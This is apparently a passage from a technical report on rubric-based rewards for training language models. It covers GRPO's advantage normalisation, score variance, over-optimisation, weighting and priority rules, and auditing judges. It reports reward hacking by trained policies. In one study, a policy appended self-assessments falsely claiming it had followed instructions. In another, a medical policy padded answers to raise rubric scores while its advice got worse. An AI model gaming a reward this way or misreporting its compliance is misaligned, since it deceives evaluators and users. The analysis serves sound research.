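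A reward with no direction probably did better than one based on correct rankings in part because the prompt already supplied a direction. The writer's instructions were to phrase every criterion so that "yes" meant a better answer, to focus on the user's request, and to avoid criteria about formatting unless the user had asked for a format. A model that can already judge fairly well what makes an answer good may mainly need training to be specific.

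Another reason is that the benchmarks counted ties as errors, so a writer could improve its accuracy just by producing fewer ties. On JudgeBench, the untrained writer was right only 36.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss, which suggests that it produced many ties. On the four benchmarks that compare two answers, if 58% to 81% of the untrained writer's errors were ties, breaking them at random would produce gains as large as those from the spread reward. The fully trained writer's results on AEOLLM, which ranks several answers, also suggest that it gained accuracy by producing fewer ties. Its accuracy in picking the top answer rose from 17.8% to 51.2%, but a measure of the whole ranking's quality rose only from 0.894 to 0.898.

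Training did not obviously make the criteria less relevant. GPT-4.1 compared rubrics from before and after training for 200 questions and picked the later ones as the better fit for the task 64.9% of the time. This is encouraging, but it relies on a model's judgment and doesn't establish that each criterion was valid.

An example from the same work shows why valid criteria aren't always enough. The question asks for the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence at landfall and gives ten options. The untrained writer's criteria checked that the answer repeated its chosen letter five times as instructed, reasoned step by step, used the correct formula and stayed on topic. Both answers met every criterion and scored 15, although one chose the wrong option because it assumed that the hurricane rotated implausibly fast.

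After training, the criteria were whether the answer stated its values for mass, radius or rotation, treated the hurricane as a disk, and calculated the rotation from wind speed and radius. The better answer scored 53 against the other's 24 and came first in all five runs. The criterion about calculating the rotation comes close to testing for the actual mistake. Most of the others give credit for showing more working. That happened to favour the right answer here, but it would also favour a wrong answer that explained its assumptions in detail.

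## What a model learns from small score differences

Developers who train a model on an evaluator's scores usually first convert each score into an advantage, which measures how much better an answer is than the other answers to the same question. With one of the most common conversions, a score difference of 0.01 points can change the model as much as a difference of a whole point.

### How GRPO scales a gap

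Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to one question.
2. The evaluator scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the advantage.
4. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

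Suppose seven of eight answers get the same score and the eighth scores higher by d. The best answer is then 7d/8 above the mean, and the others are d/8 below it. The standard deviation is d√7/8, or about 0.33d. Dividing each answer's distance from the mean by the standard deviation cancels d, which leaves an advantage of √7, or 2.65, for the best answer and −0.38 for each of the others.

| Gap d | Standard deviation | Best answer's advantage | Without the division |
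|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 2.65 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.65 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | 0.88 |

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gets 2.47 and −0.35 for the same case because it uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger.

The eighth answer to the parent of the feverish baby gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it is the only one that recommends urgent care or the only one that names a thermometer brand. Giving the brand a tiny weight in the rubric doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

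The weights do work when the answers also differ on something more important. If four of the eight answers leave out urgent care, worth 1 point, and one of the other four names a brand, worth 0.01, the brand raises that answer's advantage only from 1.00 to 1.01. The division therefore does the most harm when all the answers already include the essentials, which happens more often as the policy improves.

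*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of eight answers can exceed 2.65 in size. One extreme score, such as a judge's mistake, pushes its answer's advantage to this limit and shrinks the differences among the other seven advantages almost to nothing.

If all eight answers are equally good and the judge's scores differ only by random error, the division makes that error as large as a real difference in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Random errors mostly waste training because they partly cancel out over many questions, but the policy can learn a judge's small, consistent preference for longer answers.

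*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a case in which shrinking a reward did not shrink its effect. Agents trained with GRPO received a small extra reward for prediction, whose size varied tenfold across runs. At every size, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9, and training collapsed. Advantages cannot exceed 2.65 when eight answers are compared, but the software compared up to 200 steps at once, which allowed larger values.

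### Training without the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With yes-or-no scores, this makes little difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. A question that half the answers get right counts 1.5 times as much as one that one answer in eight gets right with the division, and 2.3 times as much without it. Rubric scores can differ by much smaller amounts, so the division can change the relative influence of questions by far more.

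The results fit this pattern. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that dropping the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and clean, as with marks for right or wrong answers in maths. Chen and colleagues also left it out when they trained GenRubric, because they wanted the absolute differences in reward to affect training.

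Image generation has the same problem. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes reward models that give nearly identical scores to similar images. GRPO magnifies the tiny gaps into what the paper calls "illusory advantage", which the image generator learns to exploit. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests discarding prompts with little variation in reward, adjusting the division that magnifies the gaps, or using a reward model that is better at telling images apart. More spread in the scores can therefore help if it reflects quality.

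The division isn't always important in practice. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that it changed GRPO's results by at most 9 points in one set of experiments and only slightly in another. The paper also notes that in the extreme case of two answers per question, the division leaves only the sign of the difference, so every comparison becomes a win or a loss.

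A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of scores across the whole batch of questions. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that this makes each question's influence depend on how much its scores vary, whereas GRPO gives the same total influence to every question with any variation. None of these changes corrects a score gap that points the wrong way, but they do stop a small one from having a large effect.

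### Why accurate scores still need spread

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when an evaluator's rewards have low variance, even if the evaluator ranks every answer correctly. Scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may put three answers in the right order, but they provide very little signal for changing the policy. The minimum training time in the proof is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times as long.

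The researchers tested this with a small model, Pythia-2.8B. They used one large reward model to stand in for true quality and trained five less accurate reward models to imitate it. They also made another version by multiplying the true rewards by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This version was perfectly accurate because it kept every ranking, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first few epochs, a less accurate model worked better than the true reward.

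Across these seven sources of reward, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. A combination of the two had the highest correlation, 0.94. Seven is a small sample, and two of the sources were perfectly accurate but had low variance, which helps explain the negative correlation.

In longer training, true quality stopped improving sooner with inaccurate rewards and could then fall. In another experiment, with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores but, because it was inaccurate, not in true quality. Razin and colleagues therefore support using an accurate evaluator that also separates the answers, but not rewarding an evaluator for separation alone.

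Their main experiments used a method that does not divide by the standard deviation. The best argument for keeping GRPO's division is that it would cancel the factor of 0.001 and restore nearly all of the lost signal. Dividing helps when an accurate evaluator's scores are too close together, but it also exaggerates the mistakes of an evaluator whose small score differences mean nothing. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which is happening.

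### Telling excellent answers from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that differences in score matter most among the best answers. The paper studies over-optimization, in which a policy's scores keep rising while its answers get worse. As training concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring answers, scoring mistakes matter less for bad answers and more for the best ones.

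Their formula makes this easy to calculate. The table gives the average true quality of the trained policy's answers, as a percentile of its answers before training. The setting β controls how closely the policy must stay to its starting point, and lower values allow more change.

| Evaluator | Light training (β = 1) | Heavy training (β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 58 | 99 |
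| Reverses the order of the worst half | 57 | 99 |
| Reverses the order of the best half | 56 | 51 |

The three evaluators look almost equally good after light training, but after heavy training, the policy trained with the one that misranks the best half has gone back to giving mediocre answers.

This gives rubric writers a good reason to compare strong answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and then refine them by looking for differences between two answers. They refined some rubrics on "good" answers from a weaker model and others on "great" answers from a stronger one, then trained policies with GRPO on the resulting scores to compare the two approaches.

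| Rubric | Accuracy on pairs of stronger answers | HealthBench score of the medical policy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 0.351 |

Policies peaked early and then declined quickly with the initial rubrics or only one refinement, but declined much later with the most refined rubrics. One added criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis of a patient with serious symptoms, an important difference between two answers that had previously tied.

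The accuracy figures count ties as errors, so some of the improvement may come from breaking ties. GPT-4.1 also judged the policies it had written rubrics for, so the HealthBench scores are better evidence than the win rates based on its judgments. The prompt for the initial rubrics suggests that a model should fail about half the criteria, the rate at which a yes-or-no criterion varies most. But the prompt also has the writer weight criteria by how much a failure would frustrate the user, and the comparisons use answers that are already strong. Both make a remaining difference more likely to matter, but they don't guarantee it.

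### A policy that vouched for itself

A policy trained on Rubric-ARM's scores shows how a preferred answer can be worse. In the ReVeR study, Liu and Wang used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on scores from several evaluators. They then tested the policies on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to difficult requests, and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions.

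| Measure | Before training | Rubric-ARM | Rubric-RM | ReVeR, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 52.9 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 53.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| IFEval, strict | 72.1 | 63.4 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| IFEval, lenient | 74.5 | 75.4 | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| IFEval answers that claim compliance (of 541) | 1 | 56 | 1 | 2 |

The Rubric-ARM policy gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, but only 2.5 after adjusting for length and formatting. On IFEval, 133 of its answers ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. The policy could still follow most instructions, but these additions often broke them. For example, a closing sentence with a capital letter violates a request for lower case. The lenient version of IFEval also checks each answer with the first line, the last line and the bold or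 italic formatting removed, and the policy scores 12 points higher on it.

On MulDimIF, another test of instruction following, accuracy fell from 51.7% to 39.3%. The policy failed 63% of the requirements about capital letters, up from 4% before training.

The pressure to separate preferred from rejected answers does not seem enough to explain the claims made by Rubric-ARM's policy. Rubric-ARM's writer learned from contrasts between such answers, but Rubric-RM learned from similar contrasts. Rubric-RM's policy made only one such claim, though it failed 34% of the capital-letter requirements. The final ReVeR rubric writer was rewarded only for separating answers in the right direction, and its policy made two claims.

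The judge is at least as likely a cause. Rubric-ARM's judge could only read an answer, while ReVeR's could run a program to count words or letters. On a task that required at least 15 uses of the letter "p", Rubric-ARM's judge preferred an answer with 13 over one with 16 in every run. If a judge can't check a requirement, an answer's confident claim to meet it may influence the judge's choice.

This drop also depended on the training method. It did not occur when Liu and Wang used Rubric-ARM's scores only to pick the best and worst of eight existing answers as training examples. GRPO kept generating and scoring new answers, which gave the policy more chances to find what the judge would accept. Liu and Wang trained each policy once, so the result shows that an evaluator can reward empty assurances, but not how often this happens or how much of it comes from rewarding the evaluator for separating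 answers.

### More points for worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more thorough experiment. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 300 steps, with eight answers per question and a rubric that added up the points for each criterion. Coverage, the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

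One of the test questions was "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

In the paper, edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases showed what the rubrics rewarded. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore omit the most important advice and still score higher by naming an extra item.

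The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum and tests this by changing how the scores are combined. Its method, ProRubric, groups criteria into two to five parts and gives credit for a part only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each part also has a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
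| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. So adding up points is part of the problem, but even ProRubric left the policy well below its starting point. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so the size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

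Under the weighted sum, appropriateness also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper doesn't firmly explain the improvement in writing.

None of these policies earned a reward for writing criteria that separate answers, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of that reward. But the training criteria came from RubricHub, which its makers describe as "highly discriminative", and every run divided score differences by the group's standard deviation. Once all eight answers recommend a referral, that division makes a small lead from naming an extra item count as much as a large one. Repeating the experiment without the division would show whether it contributed.

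The paper also found that too little spread in the scores hurts training. When ProRubric combined everything into a single part, about two-thirds of the groups had identical scores, so the policy learned nothing from them. Coverage fell to 33.5, although appropriateness stayed the same.

### Discriminators in imitation learning

Robotics researchers ran into a similar problem earlier. In adversarial imitation learning, one network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. Any difference between the two helps the discriminator. If the expert's videos have different lighting, the discriminator can identify them by the lighting alone, and the reward then gives the learner little information about the task.

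Zolna and colleagues described this weakness in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019). They found that discriminators learned to associate irrelevant visual features with the expert, which led to poor performance. To fix this, they prevented the discriminator from telling expert and learner apart in images with nothing relevant to the task, such as those from the start of an attempt. These images work like null pairs, because any difference the discriminator detects there is irrelevant.

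Researchers have since used discriminators to train language models to imitate stronger ones. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with two others, using Qwen3-4B as the student. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, the discriminator method raised accuracy from 24.2% to 27.5%. Accuracy rose to 62.5% when the stronger model scored the student's answers directly, and to 65.0% with the paper's own rubric method. The discriminator method's small gain may mean that the discriminator relied on irrelevant features, but adversarial training can also fail for other reasons.

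The rubric method also looks for differences between the stronger model and the student, but it has to state them as criteria. The rubric writer sees four answers from the stronger model, which makes it less likely to turn one answer's quirks into requirements. A separate check then applies each criterion with the answer's source hidden. On a fixed set of maths answers, this method scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with only 35% when the score was the probability that the stronger model assigned to the text. Looking for differences can therefore work well when the evaluator has to express them as qualities that can be checked.

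### Criteria that every answer meets

Developers who drop a criterion once every answer meets it no longer have to check it. With GRPO, that is the only benefit, because a criterion that every answer meets cancels out of the advantages. If GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores is removed, keeping the criterion can shrink the gaps between the answers' advantages when the rubric divides by its total weight.

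Retiring the urgent-care criterion can do harm if the policy later fails to meet it. Suppose an answer earns 1.0 for recommending urgent care and 0.3 for naming a thermometer brand. Of eight new answers, one names a brand but doesn't recommend urgent care, three do both, and four recommend urgent care without naming a brand.

| Answer | Advantage with the urgent-care criterion | Advantage after its retirement |
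|---|---|---|
| Brand, but no urgent care | −2.36 | +1 |
| Urgent care and brand | +0.90 | +1 |
| Urgent care, but no brand | −0.08 | −1 |

Retirement turns the strongest penalty in the group into a reward, so the policy would learn to repeat the dangerous answer and avoid four safe ones.

The evidence on whether policies lapse is indirect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how quickly a quality can decline when the reward does little to maintain it. In a repeat of the medical training with the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. But the physicians' criteria had never been part of the reward, and the untrained policy met only about half of them, so they differ from criteria that every answer once met.

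Hong and colleagues tracked criteria that the student had passed earlier in training. Their method rewrites the rubric around the student's current weaknesses, so it should usually drop what the student has already mastered. Even so, the student lost fewer of its passed criteria than a student trained on the stronger model's word probabilities. This is reassuring, but it compares two training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of dropping criteria. Training on maths may also protect earlier skills, because solving a harder problem often requires them, whereas a policy can write a longer list of fever tips without using its advice about urgent care.

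Developers could also keep a mastered criterion active by adding artificial failures to the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that each added failure increases the advantage of the correct answers, but warns that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

One could test this directly by training two policies on the same questions, retiring criteria for only one of them, and continuing to check both on the retired criteria. If the policy trained without those criteria began to omit urgent care more often than the other, the difference would measure the harm from retiring them.

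## Ways to tie criteria to importance

It is best to decide what matters before anyone has seen how the answers differ. Designers can also protect important criteria later with weights, thresholds and tests of the evaluator.

### Choosing the criteria

ReVeR's rubric writer works from the task alone. Designers can also require a reason for each criterion. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise problems in professional work, every mandatory criterion corresponds to a specific failure with a real consequence. One criterion rules out feedback from colleagues about an employee who may go to court, because the employee could argue that the feedback reflected personal bias. A criterion about the thermometer brand would be excluded, since nobody could name any harm from leaving the brand out.

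Rubric writers can look at a good answer, as long as it isn't one they will score. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on rubrics written by a model and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The policies scored 35.9% when the model had seen a reference answer while writing the rubrics, and 32.0% when it hadn't. Policies trained on rubrics by human experts scored 34.8%, so the reference answer seems to have supplied much of the expertise the model lacked.

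Another option is to use a fixed list of criteria for a whole type of work. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) wrote 129 criteria for financial spreadsheets. Of these, 93 apply to every task, and someone decides whether each of the other 36 is relevant. A fixed list prevents anyone from adding a criterion just because it separates the spreadsheets being compared, and it lets the team test its judge on each criterion. The method suits spreadsheets because good ones have a lot in common. In medicine, Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria worked less well than criteria written for each question.

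Comparing answers can also help to find the essentials, if the rubric writer looks at what the answers share. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has a model compare a stronger answer with a weaker one. The model's instructions describe content common to both as "likely essential" and label it critical, with a weight of 3, compared with 1 for an optional criterion. Urgent care would therefore stay in the rubric even if both answers recommended it. But two answers can also share a mistake or a habit, such as reminding everyone to drink water, so shared content still needs checking. The paper doesn't test this rule separately, and the instructions also label many of the differences critical.

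A designer who needs answers' scores to differ more can change the questions instead of the criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an image-reading model answer each training question eight times. They kept a question only if at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion, which left 9,551 of the 38,870 questions in one collection. QUBRIC keeps questions on which the starting policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%. Training without this filter lowered the policy's score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard from 76.5 to 69.7.

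If every answer handles the baby's fever correctly, the designer could ask about a baby with a normal temperature who is very hard to wake. The scores may then differ because some answers miss an emergency.

### Weights

Expert weights are the most common way to record importance. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which give each criterion between −10 and +10 points. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, the evaluator adds up the points for every criterion that applies to an answer and divides by the total of the positive points. A harmful answer can therefore score below zero.

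Accounts differ on how negative scores are handled. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each one to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) does so only for the final average, and describes this as the official method. The choice affects how much a dangerous answer counts. If one answer scores 0.9 and another −0.5, the average is 0.2 with the negative score kept and 0.45 with it raised to zero.

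Translation assessors weight errors by severity. In a common version of their framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a minor error adds 1 penalty point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. Google researchers who used MQM in a large 2021 study gave a minor punctuation error only 0.1.

People can interpret the same numeric weights differently, so *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, defines each weight in words. A criterion gets +3 if an answer without it is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete" and +1 if it is a "nice-to-have" detail. The scale goes down to −3 for an error that makes the answer actively harmful or completely invalidates its reasoning.

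These definitions don't survive simple addition. If an evaluator adds up the points, enough minor items can outweigh any serious one.

| Weights | Serious item | Minor item | Minor items needed to outweigh the serious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.3 | 4 |
| *MoReBench* | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| MQM, major error | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| HealthBench, 10 points against 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| MQM, critical error | 25 | 1 | 26 |

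The MQM weights work well for single sentences, which are seldom long enough to contain 26 minor translation errors. A chatbot's answer, however, can easily include four extra tips.

Raising the weight on important criteria may not be enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of the criteria labelled critical, which made up 13.5% of the medical rubrics, and gave no credit for formatting or repetition. The trained policy scored 25.3 for appropriateness, compared with 26.0 under the original weights. If the original weights were equal, the change raised the critical criteria's share of the available points from 13.5% to about 38%. Most of the points still came from other criteria, many of which were easier to meet.

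Gunjal and colleagues also found little benefit from importance labels. Their policy scored 38.8% on the HealthBench subset without the labels and 37.2% with them. Training on the essential criteria alone gave 34.9%, so the less important criteria were useful. But HealthBench's total score is itself a sum, so it may not show whether a policy has become more likely to miss the main point.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) tries to make the penalties for faults large enough to matter. Most rubric weight rewards including things, so the judge sets a new penalty for each fault the rubric mentions. Each penalty should be at least as large as what the answer could gain by meeting more of the criteria that the penalty protects. This directly addresses the problem in the table. But the judge also considers how much damage the fault does in the particular answer, so its general impression of the answer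 could affect the penalty. The method also can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

### Putting essentials first

Strict priority prevents minor points from making up for a missed essential. KWBench gives an answer zero if it fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise the score is

0.40 + 0.35 × share of good-to-have criteria met + 0.25 × share of ideal criteria met

Suppose a fever rubric has one essential criterion, recommending urgent care, weighted 1.0, and ten optional criteria weighted 0.3 each. One answer recommends urgent care and nothing else. Another meets all ten optional criteria but doesn't recommend urgent care. Under KWBench's rule, five of the optional criteria count as good-to-have and five as ideal.

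| Scoring rule | Urgent care only | Ten optional points only |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| KWBench's rule | 0.40 | 0 |

*GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, combines severity weights with a similar rule. Lesser faults subtract points, and a single critical error sets the score to zero. GAPS also deducts a little for any passage that matches nothing in the rubric. This discourages padding, but it could penalise good advice that the rubric's writers forgot.

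Yu and colleagues use strict priority in training. An answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Their full method beat training on final answers alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks. It changed several things at once, so the gain from strict priority alone is unknown.

Stretching scores can also undermine a sensible priority rule. Before applying its rule, the method stretches the scores on each criterion within a group of answers, so that they run from 0.5 to 1 if every answer passes. Suppose the scores on two essential criteria range from 0.97 to 0.99. An answer with 0.97 on both gets 0.5 on both after stretching. The rule then treats both essentials as only partly met and reduces the reward to zero, although the answer was originally only 0.02 below the top score on each.

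The evidence from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports judging related criteria together, but not necessarily all-or-nothing scoring. ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness when groups were all-or-nothing and 36.3 when they allowed partial credit. Removing most of the conditions that cancel a group's credit lowered appropriateness to 34.5. Those conditions also made the reward discourage unnecessary high-risk medical tests. Adding one to an answer raised its score by 0.3 points under the weighted sum but lowered it by 5.8 under ProRubric.

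Strict priority makes the judge's mistakes matter more. If a rubric has ten essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently, a perfect answer passes all ten only 60% of the time. Allowing one failure raises this to 91%, but would also let through an answer that actually omits urgent care. Poeltl and colleagues deal with this by treating the main result separately. A spreadsheet must get every final calculation right, and a program checks these against the correct answers. They tolerate a few violations of the other criteria, with a limit for each level of importance, because their judge sometimes reports violations that aren't there.

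KWBench's rule also gives the policy nothing to learn from when every answer in a training group fails an essential criterion, because all the scores are zero. When every answer passes the essential criteria, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still magnify small differences on the nonessential ones. Strict priority keeps nonessential criteria from outweighing essential ones, but it doesn't determine how much the nonessential criteria should count.

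### Differences large enough to matter

Medical researchers often set a minimal important difference, the smallest change in a score that patients would consider worthwhile. Roman Jaeschke, Joel Singer and Gordon Guyatt introduced the idea in 1989. They compared changes in patients' questionnaire scores with their reports of whether they felt better or worse, and found that a small but important change was about half a point per question on a seven-point scale.

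A common shortcut is to set the threshold at half the standard deviation of the scores. A more varied group of patients then gets a higher threshold, even if everyone values the same improvement. Asking patients takes more work, but it bases the threshold on what they value.

A developer could do the same with parents, by asking them to compare pairs of answers and finding the smallest gap in rubric scores that they care about. Suppose this gives a threshold of 5 points out of 100. Two models then answer the same 2,500 questions, and model A scores 1.2 points higher on average. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 25/√2,500, or 0.5. The 95% confidence interval is

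1.2 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or about 0.2 to 2.2 points

The interval excludes zero, so the difference is detectable. It also lies entirely below 5, so the difference is too small to matter by the parents' standard. A significance test alone would have shown only that the difference is detectable.

Equivalence testing formalises the second. The researcher chooses the largest acceptable difference in either direction, here 5 points, and concludes that the models are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. The usual test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, so the 95% interval here is slightly stricter. Drug regulators use this approach to decide whether a generic medicine reaches the bloodstream in nearly the same amount as the original.

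With only 100 questions, the same average difference would have an interval from −3.7 to 6.1. That interval includes zero but also differences larger than 5, so the developer couldn't conclude that the models are equal. Failing to find a difference is evidence of equivalence only if the test was precise enough to rule out an important difference.

A threshold on the average can still miss rare but serious faults. If model B fails to mention urgent care in 30 of its 2,500 answers, and each of those scores 0 instead of 100, its average falls by 1.2 points. The developer needs a separate, much lower limit for serious faults.

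### Ties that are right and ties that hide a difference

A judge also needs a threshold for declaring a tie. A more cautious threshold reduces invented preferences but can make the judge miss real differences. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured both effects in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*.

One experiment used pairs of answers with the same content, but added source labels and displays of evidence to one answer in each pair. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with these additions in 85.8% of judgements on one set of questions, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Stricter instructions to ignore citations turned most of these preferences into ties, as intended.

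They then made 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the decorated one left out or weakened a necessary step. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Under the fourth of five increasingly strict prompts, Claude chose the complete answer only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and both models called the rest ties. People had seen a tie in only about 12% of the pairs that Claude tied and 15% of those that DeepSeek tied.

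GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 100% of the time under the plain prompt and 2% of the time under the strictest one. The strictest prompt practically demanded ties, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as a stress test. Under the plain prompt, GPT-5.5's strong preference for citations decided comparisons between equal answers but never overrode this real difference in quality. A developer who tested only equal pairs would have chosen the strictest prompt, although the plain one did better when the answers differed in quality.

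Testing only obvious errors would also have hidden the problem. When one answer was simply wrong, the three judges remained at least 93% accurate under the stricter prompts.

Some ties were reasonable. In another 100 pairs, one answer was only a little more specific, and at least one annotator called 96 of the pairs ties. Under the middle prompts, the judges also called ties 96% to 100% of the time. Zhao and colleagues call such ties calibrated because they occur where people also see no clear winner.

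A two-step method avoided most of the trade-off. The judge first turned each answer into notes that recorded its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing support, but left out the citations. It then compared only the notes. With this method, the three judges chose the complete answer in 97% to 100% of the pairs in which the other answer was missing a step. Like the evidence-first protocol, the method separates finding the evidence from choosing a winner. It cost more than five times as much as a single judgement, and much of the judging may happen in the first step, because the notes already list missing support.

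### Auditing a judge

Zhao and colleagues' tests suggest a general audit with pairs whose importance is known in advance. The developer starts with good answers and makes three sets:

1. Null pairs, in which both answers give the same advice in different words.
2. Trivial pairs, in which one answer has a small advantage, such as a conversion to Fahrenheit that the parent doesn't need.
3. Serious pairs, in which one answer has a dangerous fault, such as leaving out urgent care.

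People who know the subject should confirm each label without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge should see all three sets mixed together, with the order of the two items varied across pairs. The table shows invented results for two judges on 200 pairs of each type. Whenever a judge misses on a serious pair, it has called a tie.

| Result | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Names a winner in a null pair | 36 (18%) | 4 (2%) |
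| Names a winner in a trivial pair | 120 (60%) | 12 (6%) |
| Prefers the sound answer in a serious pair | 188 (94%) | 140 (70%) |

Judge 1's false-difference rate is 18% (95% interval about 13% to 24%), and its missed-fault rate is 6% (about 3.5% to 10%). Judge 2 misses 30% of serious faults, five times Judge 1's rate, although its false-difference rate of 2% makes its verdicts look far more disciplined.

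The practical effect depends on how often each kind of pair occurs. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs to compare, of which 800 are equal, 150 differ trivially and 50 contain a serious fault. Judge 1 would name 281 winners, but only 47 of those verdicts (17%) would reflect a serious fault. Judge 2 would name 60 winners, and 35 of those verdicts (58%) would reflect one. However, Judge 2 would miss 15 serious faults, compared with three for Judge 1.

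Judge 1 would report 128 more false differences than Judge 2 on the equal pairs and catch 12 more serious faults. If we ignore the trivial pairs, Judge 1 is the better choice when missing a serious fault does more than about 11 times as much harm as reporting a false difference. That seems very likely for advice about a baby's fever, but Judge 2 may be better for choosing between two product descriptions.

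The trivial pairs show whether a judge can tell a small difference from a large one. A judge can reasonably prefer an answer with a useful conversion, but if it scores answers, it should give that one a much smaller advantage than it gives an answer that recommends urgent care. If the average gap is 8 points for the conversion and 10 for urgent care, the scores do not reflect importance, even if the judge always picks the better answer.

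Planted faults are probably easier to spot than natural ones, because deleting a sentence often leaves an awkward gap. The developer should therefore include some real failures in the audit and keep the audit pairs out of the judge's training data. The audit also covers only the faults that someone thought to plant.

### Testing a proposed criticism

An earlier system used statistical tests to screen criticisms before anyone acted on them. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, had a language model criticise scientific models, such as one that predicts the level of radon gas in houses. The system worked as follows:

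1. The language model read descriptions of the data and the scientific model, and wrote short programs to measure features that the scientific model might get wrong.
2. The system ran each program on many sets of data simulated from the scientific model, which showed what values to expect if that model was right.
3. It ran the same program on the real data and calculated how often the simulated values were at least as high.
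4. It adjusted the result for the number of criticisms, and kept only those that remained significant.

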